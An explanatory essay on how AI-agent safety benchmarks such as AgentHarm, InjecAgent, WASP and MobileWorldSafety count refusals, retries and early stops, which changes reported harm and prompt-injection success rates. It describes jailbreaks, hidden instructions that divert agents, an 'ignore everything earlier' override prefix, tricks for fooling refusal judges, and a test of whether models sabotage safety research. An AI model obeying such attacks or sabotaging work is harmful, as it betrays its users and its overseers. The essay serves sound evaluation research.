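Andriushchenko and colleagues check whether a jailbreak weakens an agent by comparing its non-refusal score under the jailbreak with its non-refusal score on harmless versions of the tasks. Earlier work had found jailbreaks that weakened chatbots, and a jailbreak that gets past refusals is less worrying if it leaves the agent too confused to finish a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% under the jailbreak and 82.0% on the harmless tasks, and GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, so neither agent seems to have lost much ability.

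This comparison works because both sides have few refusals, so each average covers most of the tasks. With the jailbreak, GPT-4o mini refused only 2.3% of the harmful tasks and scored 69.8%, against 79.9% on the harmless ones. Selection can explain very little of that ten-point gap. The gap suggests that the model lost some skill, that it held back without refusing, or that the harmful tasks are harder than their harmless versions.

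The jailbreak failed on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 90.5% of the tasks. Its two scores are almost identical (68.1% and 67.7%), but the first is an average over only the 25 tasks it didn't refuse, so we can infer very little from their similarity about the other 239.

### Errors in spotting refusals

The non-refusal score depends on which episodes the judge counts as refusals, so every mistake by the judge wrongly adds an episode to the average or removes one. Suppose the judge misses 10 of the 50 refusals in the original email test. Those 10 episodes then count as reached and harmless, and harm given a choice drops from 40% (12 of 30) to 30% (12 of 40). Harm per attempt stays at 12%, because the mailbox still holds 12 fraudulent emails.

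The same error rate can affect the two sides of a comparison very differently. If the judge had missed 10 more of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 225 public refusals without the jailbreak, and those runs had scored nothing, the non-refusal score would have been about 72% instead of 91%. At the same error rate with the jailbreak, the judge would miss 2 of 44 refusals, and the score would drop from 81.9% to about 81%. Missing about 4% of refusals would therefore turn the jailbreak's apparent effect from a 9-point fall into a 9-point rise.

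An attacker could also exploit the judge. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that an agent told to write a refusal between two tool calls might be tagged as refusing while it carries on with the task. They keep the harm score separate from the refusal tags so that this trick would produce a high harm score alongside a high refusal rate. The non-refusal score lacks this protection because it drops every episode tagged as a refusal.

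Even without errors, "refused" needs a definition when an agent acts first and declines later. Under the *AgentHarm* judge's instructions, a response counts as a refusal only if all of it is a refusal. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026), which uses the same benchmark software, describes a run as refused if a refusal appears at any point. An agent that orders the fake passport and then declines to continue has refused under the second definition but not the first.

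Agents can refuse more often after starting a task than at the outset. In *SafeArena*, a test of agents that browse websites, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) had people read the runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.8% of harmful tasks immediately and another 45.1% after starting on them. A judge model agreed well with the human readers, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But Tur and colleagues calculated kappa only on runs where two people had agreed with each other, which probably leaves out the hardest cases.

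### The metric in 2026

Researchers still report the non-refusal score. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tested MOSAIC, a method that gives an agent an optional safety check before each action and a special tool for refusing. They applied it to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through instructions alone, and trained smaller open models to use it. On *AgentHarm* tasks they found:

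| | Harm score | Refusals | Non-refusal harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain agent | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-4o with MOSAIC | 7% | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5, plain agent | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-5 with MOSAIC | 6% | 91% | 57% |

Agarwal and colleagues list the rise in the last column as a cost of the method, but they also give the likely reason for it. Fewer than 10% of the harmful tasks remain in the average, and these are probably the ones the model doesn't detect as harmful and therefore completes. The average could then rise without the score on any task rising. If plain GPT-4o already scored 67% on the remaining tasks, MOSAIC would have stopped most of the others without changing the score on these.

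The 0% refusal rate in the plain rows may also be an undercount. The *AgentHarm* judge tagged 48.9% of GPT-4o's runs on the public set as refusals. The plain agent in the MOSAIC study had no refusal tool, so the count may have missed refusals written in ordinary text, although the model version and set-up may also differ. If the plain agent had also refused 48.9% of tasks, and those runs had scored zero, its non-refusal score would have been 61%. Most of the 36-point rise would then come from how the researchers counted refusals.

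Ranking systems by non-refusal score can favour the wrong one. The researchers also trained a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B without the separate safety check. Its non-refusal score was 28%, against 52% for the full method, and Agarwal and colleagues name this among the measures on which the version without the check did better. But that version refused only 59% of harmful tasks, against 87% for the full method, and its harm score was 12%, against 9%. The difference in harm score is within the variation between training runs, so neither version clearly does less harm overall. The untrained Qwen3-30B refused 98% of the tasks, so it had the lowest harm score of any model in the study, 2%, even though its non-refusal score was 87%.

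Yildirim ran 176 *AgentHarm* tasks on eight newer models and reports harm scores next to refusal rates. A jailbreak raised GPT-5 mini's refusals from 44.3% to 70.5%, while its harm score fell from 16.0% to 13.2%, a change small enough to be chance, so the attack failed. But if the refused runs scored zero, the average score on the remaining runs would have risen from about 29% to 45%, and dropping the refusals would have made the attack look successful.

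Someone who tracks only refusal rates can also miss an increase in harm. The same jailbreak more than doubled GPT 5.2's harm score, from 10.1% to 23.7%, even though its refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 56.8%.

### The tone of a reply that nobody sent

Political scientists face this problem in audit experiments, where they measure discrimination by sending officials or employers identical requests under different names. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) reanalyses an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials to ask what the sender needed to do to vote. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers also wanted to know whether the replies to Latino names were less friendly.

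When an official doesn't reply, there is no tone to measure, just as there is no choice at the send tool to measure when an agent refuses at the first prompt. Among the replies received, friendliness differed by 3.5 points, which could be chance. But the name affected who replied, so the two sets of replies come from different mixes of officials. Coppock describes the quantity this comparison estimates as undefined.

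Counting silence as "not friendly" gives a clearly defined measure and a gap of 6.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 9.5. It has the same limit as counting a refusal as "no harm", because the 6.1 points combine fewer replies with any change in tone. Another approach keeps only the experiment's 719 matched pairs of officials in which both replied. The gap there is 5.6 points, but treating it as the effect on officials who would always reply requires the untestable assumption that these officials would have answered either name. Without such an assumption, that effect could be anywhere from −66 to +65 points.

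The mistake is common even among specialists. Coppock found that 7 of 20 audit experiments on legislators and 9 of 29 on employers wrongly restricted the analysis to those who responded. Across political science, *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2019) reports that 46.7% of experimental articles in leading journals from 2012 to 2014 selected on or controlled for something the treatment could have changed. Selecting on something fixed before treatment, such as a task's category, does not cause this bias.

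Selection can also happen before the subject has seen the whole treatment. In an email audit, recipients see the sender's name before opening the message, but see other details only in the body. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry in Exposure* derives the bias that results when the name affects who opens the email. It proposes either showing every detail before recipients decide whether to open the email, or writing the email so that the name doesn't affect that decision. Like a recipient who never opens the email, an agent that stops before opening a document never sees an attack hidden in it.

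## Is an agent safe if it fails before it meets the attack?

An agent may also never reach the choice being measured because it is not capable enough to get that far. This matters most in tests of prompt injection, in which an agent works for an honest user and an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or app that the agent reads, telling it to do something the user never asked for. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists web pages, tool results, tool descriptions and stored memories as ways such instructions can reach the agent.

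Suppose a bank clerk asks the email agent to answer a customer using the bank's old letters, and an attacker has added a line to one letter telling the agent to send the address book to a stranger. The choice point comes when the agent reads that line. A weak agent may open the wrong folder and give up, or answer the customer without looking at the letters. It may also read the line, try to obey, and fail to find the address book. In all these cases the agent doesn't send the address book, so a test that checks only the outcome will score the agent as safe.

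Here are invented results for two agents on the same 100 tasks:

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the hostile line | 90 | 30 |
| Sent the address book | 27 | 15 |
| Harm per attempt | 27% | 15% |
| Harm given a choice | 30% | 50% |

The weak agent looks safer than the strong one across all episodes, but less safe across only those in which the agent reached the attack. If the bank has to pick one for these tasks tomorrow, the right comparison is the rate over all episodes, which is 15% for the weak agent and 27% for the strong one, although the weak agent will also leave more customers without an answer. But the weak agent's rate may rise after an upgrade. If it learned to find the letters as often as the strong agent and still obeyed them half the time, it would send the address book in 45 episodes out of 100.

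A strong agent can obey attacks less often overall than a weak one without resisting better on the same tasks. Suppose the weak agent found only the letters at the top of the mailbox, in 30 easy tasks, and obeyed 15 of them. The strong agent found those and 60 others in harder tasks. If it obeyed 18 of the first 30 and 9 of the other 60, its overall rate is 30%, against 50% for the weak agent. On the 30 tasks where both met the attack, however, its rate is 60%, so the weak agent did slightly better. Dropping refusals causes the same selection bias, except that here skill determines which episodes remain.

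### Leaving out episodes that never arrived

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, tested six agents that operate Android phones. They planted hostile text in emails, web pages, posts, stored files and tool results across 142 tasks. A program checks the final state of the phone, and a judge model reads the log when that check is inconclusive. (On 76 such runs, the judge agreed with human labels 92.1% of the time.) Each run gets one of five labels. The attack was carried out fully or partly, the agent resisted and finished the user's task, it resisted but the task failed, or it never reached the hostile text. The published attack success rate counts full and partial attacks and leaves out the runs that never reached the text. The last column below puts them back:

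| Agent | Never reached the text | Attack success, reached tasks | Attack success, all 142 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 87 of 130 (66.9%) | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 64 of 124 (51.6%) | 45.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 58 of 118 (49.2%) | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 57 of 120 (47.5%) | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 47 of 106 (44.3%) | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 36 of 89 (40.4%) | 25.4% |

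The agents rank in the same order either way, but the gap between MAI-UI-8B and Gemini 3 Pro is 36 points over all tasks and 26 points over tasks where the agent reached the attack. So about a quarter of MAI-UI-8B's apparent advantage comes from failing to reach the attack.

Chen and colleagues go further and attribute the low rates of the last two agents, which were built specifically to operate screens, largely to an inability to carry out tasks. That explanation fits the last column better than the middle one, which already excludes runs that never reached the attack. Lack of skill could still lower the middle column if the attacks were weaker in the 89 tasks where MAI-UI-8B reached them, or if the agent read the attack text and then got stuck. Eleven of its runs ended with neither the attack nor the user's task carried out, and some of those may be failures that look like resistance.

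This exclusion is defensible when the comparison is between an attacked and an unattacked run of the same agent. An agent can't respond to text it hasn't seen, so the attack can't have changed which episodes arrive. It also works reasonably well for a defence that leaves arrivals nearly unchanged. When Chen and colleagues added a safety instruction to Qwen3.5, the number of reached tasks moved only from 124 to 127, while attack success fell from 51.6% to 37.0%. A shift in the mix of tasks can't explain much of that fall. (The agent didn't finish many more of the users' tasks, though. Runs that resisted but failed the task rose from 2 to 20.)

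Excluding tasks where an agent never reached the attack works less well for comparing two different agents, because skill affects which tasks remain and the two rates then cover different tasks. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks where both agents reached the attack. Gemini 3 Pro reached it in 130 of the 142 tasks and MAI-UI-8B in 89, so they must share at least 77. The result would still apply only to tasks where the weaker agent can get as far as the attack.

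Evaluators also have to check that an agent that reaches a page reads the hostile text on it. One user task in WASP, a benchmark described below, is to comment "we are working on it" on a software issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the hostile text. The researchers made the comment's wording depend on the description, so that the agent had to read it.

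### Resistance or non-arrival?

Attacks seem to work less well when the hostile text comes later in a task. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, each with a planned sequence of three tools. He put a hostile instruction in the result of the first tool, then repeated the tasks with it in a later position:

| Position of the text | Obeyed | Resisted | Never reached it | Success, all 20 | Success, reached |
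|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

The attack's success rate fell from 60% to 20% mostly because the agent reached the attack text less often. If the agent had still obeyed the text 67% of the times it saw it, the fall in arrivals from 18 to 7 would by itself have cut the success rate to about 23%. In one task, for example, the user asks which meetings are scheduled this week. The agent looks at the calendar, answers, and never opens the contact list, which holds the attack in the second position.

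Seven episodes reached the text at position 2 and seven at position 3, so the whole drop in compliance from 20% to 10% happened among episodes that reached it. Rashidi attributes the decline after position 2 to agents finishing early, and notes that the number of resisting episodes shows no steady trend. But among episodes that reached the text, the share that resisted rose from 33% at position 1 to 43%, 71% and 100% at positions 2, 3 and 4. Agents might really resist more at later positions, or the tasks that get that far might differ from the others. With so few episodes, the rise might also be chance.

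We can conclude very little from the zeros at positions 4 and 5. No task needs more than three tools, so the agent saw the text there only when it made extra calls, which happened five times in 40 runs. An attack that works 40% of the time would have about a 1 in 13 chance of failing all five times.

Rashidi can only approximately separate agents that resisted the attack from those that never reached it, because it infers this from the number of tool calls. An agent that has made at least three calls counts as having reached the attack text at position 3. In one calendar task, the agent called the third tool first and obeyed the text there. If it had ignored the text and stopped after that call, the method would have counted it as never reaching the attack.

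The same study found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 at any position. At position 1, Haiku made no tool call in 9 of the 20 tasks. In the calendar task, it told the user about the week's meetings without opening the calendar, so it never met the attack, but its answer was useless. In the other 11 tasks, it called at least one tool and never obeyed the attack, while GPT-4o-mini obeyed in 12 of the 18 tasks where it called a tool. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, so Haiku does seem to resist better. However, Haiku made no tool call in any of the four tasks about deleting data, so the position 1 results don't show how it responds to an attack in that kind of task.

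### Exclusions that depend on what the agent did next

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, removed the problem of arrival by starting every episode with the hostile text already in front of the agent. They paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 cases, and ran 30 agents. Many of the weaker agents produced output that the researchers called invalid, because it broke the required format, called the user's tool again or had no real content. They therefore report attack success over all outputs and over valid ones only:

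| Agent | Valid outputs | Attack success, valid outputs | Attack success, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 24.1% | 87.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.1% | 86.9% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% |

Qwen-7B looks slightly safer than GPT-4 over all outputs, but over valid outputs it is almost four times as likely to comply with the attack. Both models are long out of date.

Zhan and colleagues prefer the attack success rate among valid outputs because they attribute invalid ones to a lack of ability. Better models tend to produce more valid outputs, which supports this view. But the agent reads the hostile text before producing its output, so the attack can affect whether the output is valid. Llama 2 13B produced valid outputs in every case without an attack and in 1.7% of cases with one. Its 50% success rate among valid outputs is therefore based on about 18 of the 1,054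 cases.

The benchmark's design may explain part of that collapse. In the attacked cases, the hostile instruction replaces the content the user wanted. If an agent asks for reviews of a dentist and instead gets an instruction to book an appointment, it might reasonably call the review tool again. The benchmark treats that response as invalid, even though the agent hasn't obeyed the instruction. Excluding such cases raises the attack success rate.

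The share of excluded outputs can also differ between two attacks on the same agent. When the researchers preceded the attacker's instruction with a line telling the agent to ignore everything earlier, the valid share of Claude 2's outputs rose from 59.8% to 95.0%. The attack success rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4% among valid outputs, but only from 6.8% to 3.2% among all outputs.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, use a different condition, which is whether the agent completed the user's task. Their attacks come through skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, and through the files around them. The user's request is harmless in all 155 cases, and a program checks the results for the harmful act. They tested nine pairings of a model with the software that runs it, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Four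 of them are below, with a last column calculated from the published counts:

| Pairing | Attack success, all 155 cases | Attack success where the task succeeded | Attack and task both succeeded, all 155 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 30 of 56 (53.6%) | 19.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 23 of 66 (34.8%) | 14.8% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 7.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 15 of 62 (24.2%) | 9.7% |

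The highest and lowest of the nine pairings are the same on both published rates, but the order in between changes. With Codex, GPT-5.5 looks worse than MiniMax-M2.7 over all cases but better over cases where the task succeeded. MiniMax-M2.7 completed only 27 tasks, so the 95% interval around its 44.4% rate runs from about 28% to 63%, and GPT-5.5's advantage on completed tasks could be due to chance.

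More tasks would narrow that interval but wouldn't fix the comparison, because the attack can change whether the task succeeds. In a matched set of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% of tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. Some attacks do harm by spoiling the user's result. In one case, the agent must check invoices for fraud, and a planted note leads it to clear several bad ones. The wrong report is likely to fail the task, so a rate that counts only completed tasks would leave out this successful attack. Codex with GPT-5.5 fell for 16 of the 25 attacks that used misleading context like this, but only 2 of the 16 were in tasks it completed.

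Task success matters because a user who gets the right result is less likely to notice that anything went wrong. The last column measures that risk across all cases. Opus 4.6 is no longer the lowest on that measure because MiniMax-M2.7 so rarely completes the task, though the difference is small (15 cases against 12).

Early stops can also distort the rate over all 155 cases. In at least one run with GPT-5.5, the provider halted the work for a possible cybersecurity risk, and the benchmark recorded "attack_not_observed". Jin and colleagues found such halts only with GPT-5.5 in Codex, and only in cases that tamper with the software the agent runs. Of the 26 attacks of this kind, 3 succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 8 against GPT-5.4, so the halts may account for some of the difference.

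### Starting to obey and finishing the job

An agent that reads the hostile text and sets out to obey has already made the harmful choice, even if it then fails. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measure the attempt and its success separately. They ran agents on working copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab, where the attacker can only post as an ordinary user. The 21 attacker goals include deleting a project and changing the user's email address. Pairing each goal with two user tasks per site and two ways of writing the hostile text gives 84 tasks. A judge model decides whether the attack diverted the agent, and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Both rates cover all 84 tasks, so they differ in what counts as success, not in which episodes they include.

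Agents started to follow the hostile text in 17% to 86% of tasks but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The clearest support comes from two agents that were each diverted in 49 tasks. OpenAI's o1 completed the attack in 13 of those tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to navigate using screenshots, completed it in 5.

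Which agent set-up ranks as safer can depend on whether we count attacks the agent starts to obey or attacks it completes. GPT-4o-mini started to obey in 29 tasks with one set of agent software and in 45 with another, but it completed 2 attacks with the first and none with the second. The second set-up was also much worse at the users' own tasks (30% against 75%), so its lack of completed attacks is poor evidence of safety. However, two completed attacks are too few to establish that the ranking reverses.

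The ranking of attacks can also depend on whether we count diversions or completed attacks. One version of an attack hides the instruction in a link's web address, and the other puts it in plain text on the page. Over 42 tasks each, the link diverted o1 in 41 and led to 4 completed attacks, while the plain text diverted it in 31 and led to 10. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the link produced 34 diversions and no completed attacks, while the plain text produced 11 and 3. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that Claude, working from screenshots, may not have seen the whole address, in which case it clicked the link without reading the attacker's instruction.

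Incompetence explains only part of the gap between how often agents start the attacker's task and how often they finish it. When the researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand, they found that it often got confused and clicked on irrelevant things, but sometimes ignored the attack and returned to the user's task. A more skilful agent would get confused less often, but it might also return to the user's task more often. We can't tell from the two rates alone why an agent didn't finish the attacker's task.

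Later papers use the WASP measures differently. As a deliberate precaution, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion as a successful attack, and it reports rates of 36.1% to 61.1% on Reddit and 14.6% to 29.2% on GitLab for an ordinary agent. *ceLLMate* (2025), which tests a barrier around browser agents, objects that WASP's fixed attacks now rarely succeed from start to finish and so hardly test a defence. Its researchers replaced the agent with scripts that carried out the 12 GitLab attacks directly, and the barrier blocked all 12. This tests the barrier without relying on an agent's skill or willingness, but it doesn't measure either. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP's range of 16% to 86% simply as attack success rates. A reader who sees only that range could conclude that attackers achieved their goals in up to 86% of tasks, but the highest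 rate at which they did so was 17%.

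## How do retries and scoring software change the rate?

Evaluation software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, has default rules for early stops, so evaluators get a rate even if they never think about those stops. The rules set the denominator, so changing one option can change the rate even if every agent behaves the same way.

### What Inspect leaves out of the average

In Inspect, a program called a scorer grades each sample, which is one item of the test. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three main outcomes. The scorer can return a verdict, such as "correct", which counts in the average. It can raise an error, in which case the sample gets no score. Or it can mark the sample as unscored, for instance because a grader model wrote something that the scorer couldn't read as a grade. The guide gives an example with four samples:

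| Sample | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect answer | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | None | No |
| 4 | Unreadable verdict from the grader | None | No |

If the run continues after the error, accuracy is 1/2. By default, it would also be 1/2 if sample 3 had failed earlier, while the model was still working on the task. But if the evaluator turns on the "score_on_error" option, Inspect grades whatever the model had done before the failure. If the scorer marks that unfinished work as incorrect, accuracy drops to 1/3.

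By default, the first error ends the whole run, so an evaluator who expects errors has to set an error tolerance, such as 10% of samples.

By default, Inspect's scorer still grades a sample after a provider block, because the block doesn't count as an error. Inspect's documentation calls these blocks "model refusals", although they come from a filter. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the sample typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure at the task. If the evaluator turns on "fail_on_refusal", the block becomes an error and the sample no longer counts toward the average. The option has no effect on refusals that the model writes in its own words.

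The email test, with its 12 fraudulent emails in 100 episodes, shows how much these options matter. Suppose the scorer gives 1 if the email went out and 0 if it didn't, and the evaluator tolerates errors:

| Other settings | Episodes left out | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 10 errors | 12 of 90 (13.3%) |
| Score errored episodes | None | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Fail on refusal | 10 errors, 10 blocks | 12 of 80 (15%) |
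| Fail on refusal, with a scorer that marks model refusals as unscored | 10 errors, 10 blocks, 50 refusals | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The rates in the first and third rows measure neither harm per attempt nor harm given a choice, because they leave out some kinds of early stop and count the others as harmless. A reader who sees only "13.3%" or "15%" can't tell which kinds were left out.

Inspect reports how many samples it scored and how many it left unscored, but these counts can omit grader failures when samples are repeated. By default, it averages the repeats of each sample before counting. If an agent sends the email in one of two repeats and the grader fails on the other, the sample enters the average as 100% harmful and is counted as scored. The individual results appear in the log but not in the summary.

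### A zero can be a penalty or a reward

Scoring a failed answer as zero makes sense in a test of ability. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and errors as wrong. This keeps the denominator the same for every model and stops a model from raising its accuracy by skipping hard questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, also gives failed responses zero. In one of its runs, 860 of 36,227 responses failed, 757 of them from Ministral 3 14B Reasoning. Many of that model's records contained no readable text, so the zeros lowered its score for reasons that may have had little to do with the skills being tested.

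In a harm test, zero is the best possible score, so the same rule gives failed runs the best score. An evaluator who reuses a capability benchmark's scoring rules in a harm test will therefore make broken agents look safe.

The grader can also fail. *Scoring Policy* treats a model's unreadable answer as incorrect but leaves a grader's unreadable verdict unscored, because the tested model didn't cause the second failure. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a ready-made test of whether agents decline harmful requests, similarly marks an item as inconclusive instead of unsafe when a content filter rejects a prompt during grading. Leaving episodes unscored can still bias the rate. If a grader tends to decline the most disturbing transcripts, the unscored episodes will include more than their share of harm. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models as graders, found that one grader declined a quarter of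 the items in one task while another declined none of them.

Software can also count a halted reply as an answer. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had six models play a guessing game, asking yes-or-no questions to identify one paragraph out of as many as 1,024. The software was supposed to reject replies that had hit the token limit, but it checked for the stop reason "max_tokens", and Google's Gemini returned "MAX_TOKENS", so it treated fragments of Gemini's unfinished reasoning as moves. This affected 33 of 68 games, including all eight with 1,024 paragraphs, and Gemini lost all eight. After Potash fixed the check and lowered the model's reasoning setting, Gemini won six of eight. The original score of zero was a measurement error, though some of the improvement may come from the new setting.

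Evaluators can change the denominator again when they analyse the logs. Before Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in their hacking tests, they removed empty and incomplete runs with one line of code. They note that whether to exclude runs or fill in missing values depends on the goal of the analysis. In a harm test, the same line could remove episodes that ended early because of what the agent was doing.

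### How retries turn one rate into another

Many evaluators rerun an episode after a refusal. Suppose the software retries only after refusals, and that on each attempt the model refuses with probability 0.8, sends the fraudulent email with probability 0.1, and reaches the choice without sending it with probability 0.1.

The first attempt ends in harm 10% of the time. A second attempt happens only if the first ended in a refusal, so it adds 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points. The third adds 0.8² × 0.1, or 6.4 points, and so on. With up to k retries, the total is

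Pr(harm) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^k) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^(k+1))

| Retries allowed | Episodes that end in harm | Episodes that still end in a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 18% | 64% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36.9% | 26.2% |
| No limit | 50% | 0% |

The 50% limit equals the rate of harm given a choice on a single attempt (0.1 out of 0.2). Retrying refusals therefore moves the measured rate from harm per attempt towards harm given a choice, and a low cap on retries leaves it between the two.

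The 36.9% figure is the correct chance of harm if a user resends a refused request up to five times and accepts any other result. A determined fraudster would also try again when the agent reaches the send tool and declines. With six attempts in total, that person succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%, and with enough attempts the probability approaches 100%.

Real tasks differ in how often the model refuses them. Suppose half the email tasks disguise the fraud as marketing and half ask for it openly. The model refuses open fraud more often, but when it does start on such a task it usually finishes it. With disguised fraud, it more often notices the problem at the send tool:

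| | Disguised fraud | Open fraud | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals per attempt | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Harm given a choice | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Harm, no retries | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Harm, up to five retries | 35.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% |
| Harm, no limit on retries | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Without retries, disguised fraud leads to more harmful episodes than open fraud. With five retries, open fraud leads to more, and with unlimited retries it leads to twice as many. Open fraud's share of all harmful episodes rises from 40% to 52% to 67% across these three settings.

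Retries multiply harm by the largest factor on the tasks that the model refuses most, so those tasks come to dominate total harm. If the model refuses a task with probability r, allowing up to k retries multiplies the task's harm by (1 − r^(k+1)) / (1 − r). With unlimited retries, that factor is 1 / (1 − r), which is 3.3 for disguised fraud and 10 for open fraud.

Unlimited retries also no longer give the same rate as dropping refusals. Dropping refusals after one attempt gives 50%, because three quarters of the episodes that reach the choice are disguised fraud. Retrying until every task reaches the choice weights both kinds of task equally, which gives 60%.

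### Retry settings in practice

By default, Inspect's built-in "react" agent doesn't retry after a provider block, while its built-in "deepagent" retries up to three times at each step. If the 80% refusals in the first example were provider blocks at a single step, switching from "react" to "deepagent" would raise the harm rate from 10% to 29.5%, with the same model, tasks and filter.

Inspect can also retry samples after errors, which UK AISI warns can cause a "distribution shift". If only certain inputs trigger a bug, those inputs get more attempts, which may raise their chance of success. The guide recommends checking afterwards that the results of retried samples don't differ significantly from the others.

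Retrying after a power cut is sensible because the new episode replaces the lost one. Retrying is less safe if the agent's own actions cause the error. The bug described earlier, for example, crashes the email tool whenever a draft has an attachment. Retries will continue until the agent writes a draft without one, so the results will cover only those drafts. If the agent is more likely to send a fraudulent email when a fake invoice is attached, the measured compliance rate will be too low.

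The recommended check can miss the effect of retrying refusals. In the first example, half the episodes that reach the choice end in harm, whether they reach it on the first attempt or the sixth. Comparing the episodes that reached it on the first attempt with those that needed retries would show no difference, even though retries raised the harm rate from 10% to 36.9%. The log keeps the errors that caused each retry, so an evaluator can recalculate the rate using first attempts only.

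The software version also matters. UK AISI's release notes for autumn 2026 list a fix that makes retries after an error resume from the latest checkpoint, a saved point partway through the episode. The agent then keeps its earlier decisions instead of making them again, as it would in a retry from the beginning.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a filter declines a request to a recent Claude model, a developer can retry it with another Claude model. Inspect has an option to do this automatically, so that Claude Opus 4.8 can answer when the filter on Claude Fable 5 declines. If Opus 4.8 then sends the fraudulent email, counting the episode under Fable 5 would attribute the action to the wrong model. Inspect records which model wrote each answer. However, if the second model answers, Anthropic's service doesn't report why the first model's filter declined, so the evaluator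 can't tell which policy area the block fell under.

### A filter that blocked the same prompt inconsistently

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of a refusal. Potash's guessing game gives a reason to doubt this for provider blocks. Moonshot, which runs the Kimi K3 model, rejected the full set of 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs as "high risk", with an error (code 400) that didn't identify the paragraph responsible. Potash repeatedly split the set in half and resubmitted it, and traced the blocks to three paragraphs, one each about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual whom the authorities had purged, and a Hong Kong activist.

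The filter blocked ten identical requests in a row, although it had let the same prompt through twice before. It also stopped seven of the eight games with 1,024 paragraphs but let the other finish normally. A full game sends the paragraphs eleven times, once for each of ten questions and once for the final guess, so the filter let all eleven requests through in the game that finished. Such long runs of passes and blocks are very unlikely if every request has the same independent chance of being blocked. The filter's behaviour may have changed over time, or it may have depended on something other than the paragraphs.

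If blocks come in runs like this, five immediate retries might all fail, while one retry the next day might succeed. Readers then can't judge from the number of retries alone how much they changed the rate. Potash's solution was to count a paragraph as blocked after one block but as passed only after three passes in a row, and to replace the three paragraphs in the affected games. That works for a guessing game, where one encyclopedia paragraph is as good as another, but in a harm test, replacing whatever the filter blocks would remove the most dangerous material.

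### Going back to before the refusal

An evaluator can also change the conversation before trying again. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April 2026, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research, for example by deliberately doing a task badly. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, and a second model ran the test. The tasks included writing training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself.

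Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the auditor. It wrote the user's messages and made up the tool results. It could also roll the conversation back to an earlier point, and often did so after a refusal or when the tested model suspected a test. It could then try a different approach, so one scenario could contain several branches.

Suppose a model refuses in the first two branches and does the task in the third. The researchers used three measures, which give three different refusal rates for this scenario:

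| Measure | Refusal rate in this scenario |
|---|---|
| Last branch only | 0% |
| Any branch | 100% |
| Average over branches | 67% |

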